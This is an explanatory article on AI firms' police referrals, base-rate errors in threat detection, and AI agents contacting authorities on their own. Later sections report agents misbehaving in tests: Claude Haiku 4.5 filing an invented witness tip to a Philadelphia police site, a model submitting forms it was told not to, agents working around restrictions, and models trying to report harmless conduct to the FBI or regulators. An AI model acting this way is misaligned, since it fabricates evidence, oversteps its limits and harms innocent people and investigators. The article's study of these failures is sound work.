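# When AI models wrongly report people to the authorities: false suspicion, misidentified chemicals and mistaken police contact

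## How a conversation with an AI model can lead to the police

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor what people write to them and report a small number of users to the authorities. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both do this. The known reports mostly concern threats of violence or sexual images of children, and at least one has led to a guilty plea. Many AI models now also work as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email, a web browser or a computer's command line. An agent with such tools can write to the police as easily as to anyone else. A mistaken report can bring officers to the home of someone who has done nothing wrong.

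A conversation with an AI model can reach the police in two ways. In a *referral*, software flags the conversation, the company's staff review it, and a person decides to notify the authorities. In an *autonomous report*, an AI agent uses its tools to contact an outside party without being told to, and the recipient may be the first person to see the report.

### How a referral comes about

*Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes OpenAI's procedure, which starts with automated scanning of what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers (programs trained to sort content into categories, such as threatening and harmless), blocklists, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. They also include reasoning models, so part of the first screening relies on an AI model's judgment.

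Trained staff then review whatever the software has flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior over time. OpenAI says this step is needed because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm are investigated further. Staff assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the hard cases. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Brian Fishman, the company's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that experts on the legal team make these judgment calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

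Most cases end long before a referral to the police, usually with a ban, which the user can appeal. OpenAI does not describe any way to appeal a referral, or say that it notifies the person referred.

Anthropic's privacy policy is more informative about when the company allows itself to disclose data than about the steps that lead there. ConductAtlas, a website that sets old and new versions of company policies side by side, shows the wording that took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic may share personal data with law enforcement where it has a good-faith belief that this is reasonably necessary for one of four purposes:

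- to comply with the law or with an enforceable government request;
- to prevent serious harm to a person or to property;
- to detect, prevent or address fraud or other illegal activity;
- to enforce its terms, or to protect the rights, property or safety of Anthropic, its users or others.

The previous version named health and safety, fraud and credit risk, with a catch-all for anything else the law permitted. The new text names illegal activity in general. It doesn't require violence or urgency, so its wording could cover a suspected drug offense. OpenAI's referral standard, which focuses on imminent harm to others, would not obviously cover one. The Anthropic clause is a permission and gives little indication of practice, since the company's publicly known cases concern threats of violence. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July changes apply only to consumer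 accounts, and business customers and developers have separate terms.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* describes an arrest report from Lee County, Florida. According to the article, Anthropic monitors chats for key phrases and threatening content, and sends some of them to human reviewers depending on severity. On September 26, 2026, a user allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and a message the next day allegedly mentioned a new gun. The reviewers reported the conversation. Officers detained a woman at her home without incident, and court records list a felony charge dated September 30. She said the conversation was a "diary".

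Tom's Hardware collected other cases that ended differently. In August a user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive in a Claude chat and wrote that he had bought a rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest or charge him. OpenAI reported a man in Florida to the FBI over messages about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

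It is harder to establish exactly what a company hands over, and OpenAI does not list it in the April account. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI tipped off the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's queries, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the Brazilian investigators lacked the replies that might have shown whether the exchange was, for example, a role-play.

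Identity is another weak point. When OpenAI first disclosed the practice in August 2025, Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, asked how the company works out where a user is and how it guards against swatters, who could type threats under someone else's name to provoke an armed police raid on that person.

### False positives, false negatives and thresholds

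Any system that detects dangerous cases can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a harmless case that the system flags as dangerous, as when a smoke alarm goes off over burnt toast. A *false negative* is a dangerous case that it misses, such as a cable that smolders behind the wall without setting off the alarm. The *threshold* is the amount of smoke that sets off the alarm. Lowering it will catch more smoldering cables but also cause more false alarms over burnt toast.

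Before a conversation leads to a police visit, software must flag it, a reviewer must escalate it, and the company must decide to notify the police. Each step has its own threshold, and the main protection this route offers innocent users is that a conversation must cross all three.

OpenAI has changed its criteria for referring cases to the police. Under the August 2025 wording that Al-Sibai quoted, the company might refer a case that involved an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". It later emerged that OpenAI had banned, but not reported, the account of the person who went on to carry out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada. In February 2026, the company wrote to Canada's AI minister that it would report that account today. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reported the company's explanation that its protocols now made more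 allowance for users who do not discuss the target, means or timing of planned violence. The April description of the protocols repeats this and calls the criteria flexible.

OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" in each revision, but staff may now infer it from less detail in what a user writes, so reviewers have to guess more. All else equal, they should miss fewer real threats but report more harmless users. OpenAI also brought in behavioral experts over the same period, and their judgment may have made the reviews more accurate. No public data shows which effect is larger.

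A better detector can flag fewer harmless images without missing more abusive ones. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests with partner organizations, it flagged 48% fewer images than the older method while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). This means that at least 48 of every 100 images the older method flagged were not abusive. These were flags for human reviewers to check, and nobody had yet reported anyone because of them.

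### How many reports there are

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Before 2026, the reported figure was roughly 15 to 30 a year. If both figures are right, the yearly pace has risen more than 25-fold. The comparison is loose because OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter. Rijo notes that the company's October post also omitted the countries and agencies that received the referrals, the number that led to arrests or charges, and the number of users or conversations they came from. Without those details, it is impossible to tell how much of the growth comes from the looser criteria and how much from more users, more reviewers or more people plotting violence.

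Child-protection reports are far more numerous. US companies must by law report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find to the CyberTipline, a service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. Anthropic (2026) submitted 15,079 in the same months. Hash matching produced 12,614 of these, or about five in six, a classifier that detects previously uncatalogued images produced 2,018, and 193 concerned conduct such as grooming or trafficking. The risk of error depends on the method, because a hash match ties a file to one that someone has already examined, while the classifier has to assess an image that is new to it.

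These totals are hard to interpret because the same image can appear in several reports and one report can cover several images, as *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* explained in December 2025. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed that year's increase to greater review capacity, new features for uploading images and the growing popularity of its products. A rising count may therefore be due as much to closer review as to an increase in crime.

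Police requests to AI companies for user data are counted separately from the reports companies make to the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for account information, 146 for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests. In the previous six months, according to OpenAI, the numbers were 224, 75 and 10, and the company disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic publishes a similar tally, but Tom's Hardware points out that it leaves out the referrals Anthropic makes to the police on its own initiative.

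None of these figures shows how many reports were wrong, because a referral count only counts decisions to report. Calculating an error rate would require knowing what the police found in each case. Even then, some reports would be hard to classify, since neither an arrest nor the absence of charges proves whether a report was justified. More than 200 referrals could mean many attacks prevented or many pointless visits. OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support, one of them about the Brazilian farmer, who denies guilt.

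The closest figure to an error rate is for account bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received about 398,000 appeals and reversed about 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. This rate can't be applied to police referrals, which go through more review, and it doesn't cover the great majority of banned users, who never appealed. The figure exists because banned users know they were banned and can appeal.

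OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that updates will follow every six months. The first edition will cover July to December 2026 and is meant to explain how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence, with anonymized examples and data on how well the safeguards work. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not listed any metrics or committed to publishing even referral counts by country. The most useful number would be the share of referrals that police investigated and closed as unfounded, but OpenAI would need police cooperation to compile it.

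### When an agent makes the report itself

The autonomous route is technically simple. A user or company gives an agent a task and access to some tools. At each step the model produces text, and ordinary software carries out any commands in that text, such as sending an email or submitting a web form. Anthropic acknowledges in its July policy that, depending on the permissions a user grants, some of Claude's outputs may have effects outside the service, such as sending communications. Unless someone has set the software to ask for approval first, it sends a message to the police the same way it sends one to a colleague.

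O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* concluded in October 2025 that any model that can send an email or make a phone call could try to contact the police, whichever company built it. Anthropic had already disclosed that its models sometimes did this in tests. The essay attributes the behavior to conflicting instructions. Developers tell models to respect privacy and also to avoid aiding crime, and no set of rules settles in advance which should take priority. Its author believed at the time that nobody had seen such a report outside research.

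In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, and that in a separate incident a model had submitted forms to another government site when it should have stopped before submission. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company described most of the behavior in its disclosure as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. On that explanation, an agent may file a report simply to finish a form, without suspecting anyone.

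When an AI model sends a report on its own, the thresholds for staff referrals do not apply. No reviewer at the company judges whether the risk is imminent and credible before the message is sent, and the report would not appear in a count of staff referrals.

### Three different mistakes

Reports can go wrong for different reasons, which call for different remedies. One reason is *hallucinated suspicion*, where the model makes up facts or identifies a crime that its material does not show. For example, an agent sorting invoices might describe a fraud that does not appear in them. The danger is greatest in autonomous reports, because the agent writes the accusation itself and the recipient may have nothing to check it against. A reviewer handling a referral can at least open the conversation and check whether it contains the reported words.

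*Misread context* means missing the innocent purpose of real words or images. O'Reilly gives the example that planning a murder and writing a murder mystery can produce similar sentences. Rereading the transcript may not help, because the fact that would clear the user, such as a publishing contract, is often not in it.

The remaining mistake is about substances. A model might mistake one chemical for another, or identify it correctly but be wrong about whether it is a *controlled substance*, one listed in a legal schedule that restricts making, selling or possessing it. The report would then be false even if the user really wrote the words reported and their purpose was clear. No documented case shows a chatbot's chemical error leading to police contact. The risk is an inference from three things that researchers and reporters have documented separately: models get chemicals wrong, companies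 and agents report people, and police act on a first, unconfirmed identification.

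## Base rates: why an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people

Very few chatbot users are planning to kill anyone. Software that looks for those few has to check everyone else too, and a small error rate across millions of harmless people can produce far more false flags than correct ones. The likelihood that a report is correct therefore depends on how rare the danger is as well as how accurate the detector is.

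### From error rates to precision

Four quantities are involved:

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases examined that really are what the detector looks for.
- *Sensitivity*, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of real cases that the detector flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real.

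A developer can measure a detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate in a laboratory, on any mixture of real and harmless examples. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, changes with the mixture. It is also the figure that matters to a police officer who has received a report and wants to know how likely it is to be true.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, connects the four. Take *N* users and call the base rate *b*, the sensitivity *s* and the false-positive rate *f*. Then *b* × *N* users are dangerous, and the detector flags *b* × *s* × *N* of them. The remaining (1 − *b*) × *N* are harmless, and it flags (1 − *b*) × *f* × *N* of those. Dividing the true flags by all flags makes *N* cancel out:

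precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When the danger is rare, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so half the flags are real only if the false-positive rate *f* is about as small as *b* × *s*. If the danger affects one user in a million, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand is roughly a thousand times too high for even half the flags to be real.

Ignoring base rates can also lead people to misread confidence scores. In Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions*, the researchers Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson explain that engineers choose a confidence level, such as 95%, at which a system triggers an alert. We can conclude that 95% of the alerts are real only if the developers calibrated the scores on a population with the same base rate as the one the system monitors. If half of the calibration examples were real threats, the scores will be much too high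 for a population in which one person in a million is dangerous.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. They are not estimates for any company.

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning violence. The company's software flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 planners and about 100,000 harmless users, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 is planning violence. The software is still 99.9% accurate by the usual measure, the share of users it classifies correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9999% accurate by the same measure.

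A reviewer now reads the flagged conversations and passes on 80% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones. A second reviewer, who has the same rates and judges independently, checks what the first one passed on.

| Stage | Planners left | Harmless users left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| After the software | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| After one reviewer | 72 | about 1,000 | about 7% |
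| After a second, independent reviewer | about 58 | about 10 | about 85% |

If the company reported everyone who remained after the first review, about 14 of every 15 reports would be wrong. After the second review, most reports would be correct.

Odds make it easier to see why. Each check multiplies the odds that a case is real by its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. That ratio is 900 for the software and 80 for each reviewer. The odds start at one to a million, so no single check is nearly strong enough to make a flagged case likely to be real. The software raises the odds to about one to 1,100, the first reviewer to one to 14, and the second to almost six to one.

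An AI agent that emails the police on its own initiative skips both reviewers. If it had the same error rates as the software in the example, it would send about 1,100 mistaken reports for every correct one. Real agents may do better or worse.

The extra checks also lose real cases. The software misses 10 of the 100 planners, the first reviewer dismisses 18 and the second another 14, so 42 planners go unreported. Without the second review, those 14 would be reported, but so would about 990 more harmless people, or nearly 70 for each additional planner. Lungu and Johnson point out that medicine often accepts such a trade: tests for infectious diseases allow extra false positives to avoid missing contagious patients, and medical professionals then examine the people who test positive. The comparison is limited, because a mistaken police visit is more serious than a second blood test.

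The result also depends on the base rate, which nobody knows for planned violence. If 1,000 of the 100 million users were planning violence instead of 100, the same three stages would have a precision of about 98%. If only 10 were, precision would be about 37%, so most of the people reported would be harmless even after two independent reviews.

### When the second check repeats the first one's mistakes

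The jump from 7% to 85% assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent, so that the second is fooled by only 1% of the 1,000 harmless cases that fooled the first. But those cases are the harmless conversations that look most like real plans, and a second person reading the same transcript may well find them alarming for the same reasons.

If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the second check changes nothing, and 72 planners and 1,000 harmless users remain. The result is worse if the second reviewer repeats all the false alarms but judges the real cases independently. Then 58 planners and 1,000 harmless users remain, and precision falls to about 5%.

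Even partial overlap between the two reviewers' mistakes greatly reduces precision. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake in half of the harmless cases and judges the rest independently, about 505 harmless users remain flagged and precision is only 10%. If it repeats the mistake in one case in ten, 109 harmless users remain flagged and precision is about 35%, far below the 85% that full independence would give.

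The same problem can affect the first reviewer. The 1% error rate has to hold for harmless conversations that the software has already flagged, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones. A reviewer who does well on a random sample of chats could do much worse on these.

A second check helps most when it uses new information, such as the user's earlier conversations or evidence about whether a named target exists. Adding another AI model may help less than it appears to, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

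### What police found in child-abuse reports

Reports of suspected child sexual abuse material are one of the few kinds of company report with published outcomes, and they also provide something close to a measured base rate. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or about three in a million. The true share may be higher, because the count excludes any material Microsoft missed. A detector with the false-positive rate from the worked example would wrongly flag about 9.6 million of those items.

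Real detectors can do far better. Google's hash matching flagged 1,834 items in the EU in 2024, and human reviewers confirmed all but 10. A detector can therefore be precise even when its target is rare, as long as false matches are rarer still. Yubo, a social app, uses software to look for new abuse images and grooming. Its moderators took no action on 13% of the flagged cases in 2024, down from 20% the year before. Detecting threats in chatbot conversations is more like Yubo's task than Google's, because users can phrase a threat in endless ways.

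The European Commission lists these percentages as error ratios. Google's and Yubo's are the share of flags that were wrong, which is the complement of precision and doesn't directly measure the false-positive rate. Meta instead divided the roughly 1,800 items it restored after appeals in 2024 by the 1.5 million it acted on, which gives 0.12%. This method counts every unchallenged decision as correct, and users appealed over only about 76,900 items.

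All of these are companies' own assessments. Police see the reports later, after the US clearinghouse NCMEC has passed them to the country concerned, and the police results look much worse. The Irish figures come from police answers to a civil-liberties group, the ICCL, which published them in *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022). The Swiss figures come from *Massnahmen zur Bekämpfung von sexueller Gewalt an Kindern im Internet* (2023), by the Swiss government (the Bundesrat), and the German ones from Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA (2025).

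| Country and year | Reports received | Share of reports | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 20% | Police marked the content as child abuse material |
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 11% | Police marked the content as not child abuse material |
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 10% | "Actionable", a term the police did not define |
| Switzerland, 2022 | 12,737 | 71% | Unusable because police could not identify the content as illegal |
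| Switzerland, 2022 | 12,737 | 6% | Unusable for technical reasons |
| Switzerland, 2022 | 12,737 | 20% | Forwarded to cantonal authorities |
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | 52% | Relevant under German criminal law |

Only 10% of the Irish reports were actionable, but that does not mean 90% of the people reported were innocent. In 940 cases the internet address gave the police no usable lead, a problem unrelated to what the image showed. In another 506 the police could not determine the age of the person pictured, and they placed 606 "below the threshold" without explaining what that meant. The clearest false positives are the 471 reports they marked as not abuse material. Their examples of content they would not pursue included children playing on a beach, nudist pictures and adult pornography.

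The precision of the Irish reports depends on how the unclear groups are counted. It could be as low as 20%, if only the 852 reports that police marked as abuse material count as correct, or as high as 89%, if all but the 471 do. If the "actionable" reports were also real cases, it was 30%. This figure treats them as separate from the reports marked as abuse material, because the categories add up to the total only if the two groups don't overlap.

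The Swiss figures are more damaging to the detectors, since most of the unusable reports were rejected because of their content. The Bundesrat explains that these mainly involved legal images of people who looked younger than they were, or pictures of minors in the style of a modeling contest. The text gives the forwarded share as 20%, but the accompanying charts show 2,055 of 12,737 reports forwarded, which is 16%. The charts show a share of only 7% in 2018, so the reports have become more useful, though most are still not forwarded. Swissinfo's *US apps send thousands of private photos to Swiss police* put the criminal share at about 10% of 9,000 pictures in an earlier year and described the rest as ordinary photos, such as families relaxing at the beach.

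Germany's 52% is the highest of the official figures, but it too comes from an early stage. The BKA judged 106,353 reports relevant under criminal law. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times. One case may combine several reports, so dividing 16,000 by the total number of reports would not give a reliable success rate. In a reply published by the transparency platform FragDenStaat, the BKA said it is not told whether the states open proceedings or how these end. The Swiss federal police also lack precise figures on the proceedings that cantons open.

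Google's reviewers confirm more than 99% of flags, but Swiss police can use fewer than a quarter of the reports they receive. Part of the reason must be that the two groups are counting different things. Google's figure covers known files on its own services, while the Swiss police receive reports from many companies, which use several detection methods. A reviewer applying company rules and an officer applying Swiss law can also disagree about the same picture without either making a mistake, so a detector's precision depends on what counts as a real case.

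Searching where offenders are more common seems to help. Swiss police also monitor file-sharing networks for illegal material, and in 2022 this produced 154 reports to the cantons and 120 criminal proceedings. Part of that success comes from the police identifying a provider of the material before they send a report. Reports made by people rather than software can also be imprecise. Members of the public send the federal police about 300 reports a month through an online form, and only a small part of these concern punishable content.

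A reporting system with low precision can still be useful, because one report among many unusable ones can stop serious abuse. World Radio Switzerland's *US NGO discovers Swiss child abuse cases* describes how investigators found a former childcare worker, suspected of abusing at least 15 young children, only after a tip from the United States. But the other reports in such a system also name people, and the police have to decide what to do about each one.

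### Bank reports and the wrong denominator

US financial institutions must file a *suspicious activity report* when a transaction may indicate money laundering, tax evasion or another crime. These reports resemble referrals from AI companies, because in both cases a private business reports its own customer to the government on suspicion.

No reliable official figure shows how many of these reports help a case. MeriTalk quotes federal auditors who found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track whether bank reports were useful. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, therefore cannot give banks full feedback. In 2021 Congress ordered the Justice Department to supply annual statistics, including how often the reports contributed to arrests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, then found that the office drafting the department's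 report had not worked with the department's statistical official to design it.

According to agency figures in Vixio's *US Agencies Report Continued Satisfaction With FinCEN Data Tools*, almost 15% of active FBI investigations in fiscal year 2023 had links to suspicious activity reports or to reports of large cash transactions. In almost 90% of the criminal cases that the tax authority recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, the main subject was connected to a bank filing.

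Both percentages measure the share of investigations that involved a report, whereas precision is the share of reports that involved a crime. In the worked example, the software flagged 90% of the planners, yet fewer than one flag in a thousand was right. Likewise, we can't tell from the tax authority's 90% whether most reports concern innocent customers or criminals.

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of the cash reports in FinCEN's portal that institutions filed between 2014 and 2023. Institutions filed about 167 million in that period. They must file one whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, whether or not anything seems suspicious. This rate of use is a poor stand-in for the precision of reports based on suspicion, since officers may find nothing in a report they open and may never open one that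 describes a crime.

The number of cash reports depends heavily on the $10,000 threshold, which dates from 1972. GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

### Few reports can still be mostly wrong

OpenAI's 200 or so police referrals in a quarter are a tiny number for a company with so many users. That count alone can't establish that the company reports only the clearest cases or that its referrals are almost always right. The referrals may be that accurate, since strict criteria and careful review both make mistakes less likely.

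After its first review, the hypothetical company still has 72 planners and about 1,000 harmless users on its list. A second, independent review would leave 68 people to report, 58 of them planners. If the company instead picked 68 names at random because its staff had no time for a second review, it would report about 5 planners and 63 harmless people. An outsider who saw only the totals could not tell the two policies apart. Reducing the number of reports improves precision only if it removes harmless cases at a higher rate than real ones.

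Reporting few people limits the harm. If a company reports 68 of its 100 million users, it has wrongly reported fewer than one in a million users, even if all 68 are innocent. The number of users planning violence also limits how many reports can be right. If only 100 users are planning violence and the company reports 200 people, at most half of those reports can be right.

Large numbers are no more informative. The BKA's *Keine Entwarnung* gives a count of more than 100,000 criminally relevant reports for 2025 but not the total number received. A Swiss hotline run by the child-protection foundation Kinderschutz Schweiz received 4,472 reports in 2024, partly because of a temporary wave of automated reports, and 2,432 in 2025. The Swiss federal police examined the content behind that wave and found it was not criminally relevant.

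News reports are a poor substitute for outcome data. Journalists often learn of a referral from an arrest report or a court file, and there may be neither when officers visit someone and find nothing. News reports are therefore likely to overrepresent well-founded referrals.

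## Hallucinated suspicion: when the model invents the evidence or the crime

In a hallucinated suspicion, the model may invent the evidence, such as a payment that never happened, or it may misread real evidence as a crime, such as by treating a secretive memo about a harmless practice as proof of a cover-up. Invented evidence is easier to catch, because anyone with the company's account books can check whether a payment was made. If the payment is real and only the crime is invented, the books will match the report even though the accusation is false, and the checker has to find out why the company paid.

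### Why a language model can do either

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, given the text so far, and software picks one of the likely ones. The model learns these probabilities from a vast amount of human writing, so its output resembles what people write in similar situations. True statements are often likely because much of what people write is true and because developers add further training that rewards accuracy. But the basic procedure does not check a finished sentence against a record of what happened.

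Nearly everyone who fills in a police form for witness tips claims to have seen or heard something. A sighting is therefore the most plausible text to put there, whether or not there was a witness. In PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, a law professor explains that a model produced a real false tip because it needed an example and wrote what tips usually sound like. The professor adds that agents learn many of their skills by trial and error and are rewarded for success. If training rewards finished tasks too generously, an agent may learn to fill in a form it should leave blank.

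The same tendency can lead a model to invent a crime. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduces a tool for testing models in simulated situations, relates this to "Chekhov's gun", the principle that every element in a story should matter to the plot. Stories about corporate crime often open with a memo asking staff to keep something quiet, and the memo nearly always turns out to matter.

Real companies keep many harmless things secret. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of every 10,000 companies are hiding a crime, and that 9 of those 10 have a memo urging secrecy. If 5% of the innocent companies have one too, that adds about 500 companies, so only about 2% of the companies with such a memo are hiding a crime. An agent whose output follows the pattern of fiction would repeat the base-rate mistake by using the base rate found in stories, and would treat the memo as near-proof.

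### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false witness tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved homicides. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for random web pages and then carried them out. One of those pages was about a killing and had a tip form.

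The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the text of the tip. The supposed witness recalled seeing "someone matching the description" around a street named on the page, during the same period, and invited the police to get in touch. But Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page gave no description of a suspect. The model also left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the police had no way to get in touch.

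Anthropic had given the model a list of banned actions: logging in, opening accounts, buying things, typing in personal details and sending anything that could do damage. Nothing on the list barred it from sending an ordinary web form. A person with the same list would probably have understood that they shouldn't make up an eyewitness account. The professor in PhillyVoice argues that the model instead treated anything not on the list as acceptable.

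Adding another item to the list might not have prevented the tip. In a different evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission of a form. According to Search Engine Journal, the model submitted forms several times anyway because it wrongly assumed that another confirmation page would follow. Software that blocks submission would be more dependable than an instruction, because it would still work when the model misread the page.

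Anthropic attributed most of its recent incidents to "persistence", which explains the Philadelphia tip poorly because no restriction prevented the model from submitting it. Anthropic's specific explanation of the tip is more convincing. The company said the test transcript suggested that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though further analysis might change its view.

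The tip went unnoticed for ten weeks. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing records of its models' activity in July, at first mainly from cybersecurity tests that were meant to run without internet access. The company later extended the review to tests on live websites. It found the tip on September 28 and, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, then stopped the automated testing process that had produced it.

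The police say that Anthropic told them on October 7, but PhillyVoice and ITmedia both give October 8. ITmedia adds that Anthropic had first completed a technical check. By either date, more than a week had passed since the discovery. Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on October 9.

The police had not noticed the tip either. When they searched their records, they found it marked as spam, and it had never reached the unit that vets tips for investigators. Officials did not explain why. The filter may have detected something false in the message, or it may have reacted to the empty contact fields. In that case, it might also block a real witness who wished to stay anonymous, and an agent might get past it by inventing a name and phone number.

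The police and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the incident was. The department objected to an AI system presenting fabricated information as though it came from someone who knew about a homicide, and it called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. Anthropic seems to be right about the immediate harm, since no detective spent time on the tip. But the harm stayed small because of the spam filter, which Anthropic did not control. The company has since said that it is changing its training, and it has cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work.

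The tip accused no user and named no suspect, and by Anthropic's account the model did not suspect anyone. Still, the case shows that a commercially available model could put an invented witness statement into a police department's records although nobody had requested or approved a false tip. If the page had described a real suspect, the same sentence would have placed that person near the scene of a murder.

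A single tip is not enough to estimate an error rate, and very few of the tasks people give agents involve the police. But PhillyVoice notes that Google, Perplexity and Anthropic already offer browser agents that fill in forms for ordinary users. Anthropic reviewed the records afterwards, but those users are unlikely to.

### Reports of harmless conduct

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes reported people in tests, in its *System Card* (2025) on the safety testing of that model and a smaller one. Fortune (2025) described one test in which Claude Opus 4 alerted authorities that someone was using it for "unethical" ends.

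In a passage that BGR quotes, Anthropic wrote that this behavior might be appropriate in theory but risked error if users gave agents "incomplete or misleading information". The company advised caution with instructions that encourage a model to act on its own initiative in ethically sensitive situations.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, each model ran a small vending-machine business that paid a fee of $2 a day. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that it had closed the business, which the simulation did not allow. When the fee kept coming out of the account, the model tried to report this legitimate charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

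Anthropic studied such reports more systematically in October 2025. It used Petri, its tool in which one AI model (the auditor) plays the people and software around the model under test, and another (the judge) scores the transcript. The researchers made each model an autonomous agent in a fictional organization, gave it a routine task such as summarizing documents for a meeting, and buried signs of wrongdoing in the files. They avoided instructions such as "act boldly", which might have encouraged a report, and gave the agents ordinary goals such as protecting shareholders' interests.

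After reading transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the researchers picked out four features that might matter and varied them across several companies' models:

| Feature varied | Effect on reporting to outsiders |
|---|---|
| How independently the agent worked | Autonomous agents whose goal conflicted with the wrongdoing reported far more often; agents that answered to a user usually told the user |
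| Whether senior managers were involved | Agents went to outside authorities only when managers were clearly implicated; otherwise they preferred to raise the matter internally |
| Dramatic remarks, such as one that the drug regulator must not find out | Measurable effect only in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Whether there was any wrongdoing | Reporting was less frequent without wrongdoing, but some models still did it |

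The scenarios without wrongdoing are the clearest test of hallucinated suspicion, and models sometimes tried to report the companies in them. In one, a company was dumping clean water into the ocean. The files included a statement that this was safe, but also messages about keeping it "under wraps" and about how it might look. In another, the supposed wrongdoing was that a company put sugar in candy.

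The researchers suggest that the models were partly playing a role in what looked like a story, where whistleblowing would be expected to come next. The results only partly support this. If story structure were the main cause, the dramatic remarks should have increased reporting in most models, but they did so in only two. In the clean-water files, the messages about secrecy may instead have outweighed the statement that the water was safe. A human auditor might also have doubted that statement, but could have had the water tested before calling a regulator. Under either explanation, the authorities would have received a report of a crime that did not happen.

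The experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers counted only the most extreme attempts, those the judge scored 9 or 10 out of 10. The auditor sometimes asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities ought to know, which tested whether the model would follow a hint. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, before Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may behave differently.

An agent that had a person to report to usually took its suspicion to that person, who could then recognize an innocent explanation before any outsider heard the accusation. Anthropic concluded that autonomous reporting is generally inappropriate for current systems, partly because they often see a limited or skewed selection of the facts and misunderstand what they do see.

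### Agents that disclosed a suspected fraud

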